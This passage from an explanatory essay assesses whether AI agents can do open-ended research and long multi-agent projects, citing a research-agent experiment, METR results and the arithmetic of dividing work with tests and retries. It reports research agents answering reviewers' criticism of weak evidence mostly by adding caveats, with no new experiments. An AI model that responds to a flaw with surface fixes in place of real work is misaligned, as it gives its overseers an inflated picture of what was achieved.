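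Writing code had the lowest success rate of these, despite agents' success with MirrorCode. The systems that run OpenAI's models are large, private and already in use, so working on them is probably more like making LoLBench's changes to existing systems than like rebuilding a command-line tool. Success at building a program from nothing therefore doesn't carry over reliably to other programming, let alone to research.

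### Research without an answer key

In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no test suite, an experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team asked the researchers behind two AI papers to write down the papers' main research questions. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or looked them up. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to investigate one question and write a paper.

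The agents did the engineering on their own, but the original authors rejected both papers. These reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly dropped those ideas after testing them on poor or artificial data. The agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after that.

Both agents finished with hours left and less than half of their budget for model calls spent. ProgramBench's agents had also stopped early, and more feedback helped them, but it might not have fixed the research papers. The research agents used AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same problems that the human authors later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their findings. A failed test at least shows an agent which output has to change, but a reviewer's comment that the evidence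 is weak may require a new experiment or a different idea, and the agents did not produce one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The research team acknowledges these problems. It also acknowledges its reputation for scepticism about rapid automation of research, and it included collaborators with other views. These collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become too attached to their first approach, which another scaffold might help with. The study therefore shows that these agents failed under these conditions, but it doesn't show how often agents would fail at research in general.

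Newsroom America reports similar results from METR's November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason may be that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. Developers can calculate that reward automatically for code by running tests, but they have no such check for whether a research direction will prove worthwhile a year later.

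At OpenAI, the division between ideas and engineering is becoming less clear. According to Infobae, researchers working on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are the researchers' recollections, and colleagues who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

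### Splitting a long project among agents

One might argue that agents that can reliably complete tasks of a few hours can complete a project of any length, because someone can divide it into short tasks. The Bun port is the best example, since agents could translate its 1,448 files separately. On this argument, a time horizon limits what a single agent can do in one attempt, but not what a well-organised group of agents can do.

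Dividing a project into smaller tasks makes success less likely by itself. Suppose a two-week project consists of 20 tasks that would each take a person four hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon has about a 66% chance of completing each task, using the same slope as earlier. If all 20 have to succeed and nobody checks them, the chance of finishing the project is about 0.02%, compared with 25% on METR's curve for one agent doing the whole job.

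Now suppose a reliable test shows whether each task succeeded, and agents can try each one up to five times. The chance of completing a given task rises to 99.5%, and the chance of completing all 20 to about 91%. The improvement comes from detecting failures and trying again, which explains why the successful large projects depended heavily on existing tests.

The 91% figure holds only if every new attempt at a task has the same 66% chance of success. In practice, models complete some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. If one of the 20 tasks is beyond the model, more attempts will not finish the project, and a person has to solve that task or find a way around it. Carlini did this when all 16 agents on his C compiler got stuck on the same fault in the Linux kernel.

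The tests also have to be right. Peng, Lyu and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from hand-written tests, but with 32.4% of those from tests taken from existing code changes. If many of those disagreements come from mistakes in the tests, a system that retries until a test passes will sometimes keep faulty code and build on it. ChainSWE's results suggest what can happen next.

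Someone also has to decide how to divide the work. For Bun, the existing files made this easy. In LoLBench, agents solved far more tasks when given a list of the files to change and a description of the interfaces. An agent that plans work for others has to work out both first. The two research papers would have been even harder to divide, since the results of one experiment should determine the next.

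Extra agents save little time when each step has to wait for the one before, and they don't speed up work that only people can do. If agents do 80% of a project 100 times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project goes about 4.8 times as fast (1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100)). Even if the agents finished their share instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. AI as Normal Technology makes this argument about AI research, and it applies equally to a company that has to decide what its software should do, check that customers can use it, and fix what the tests missed.
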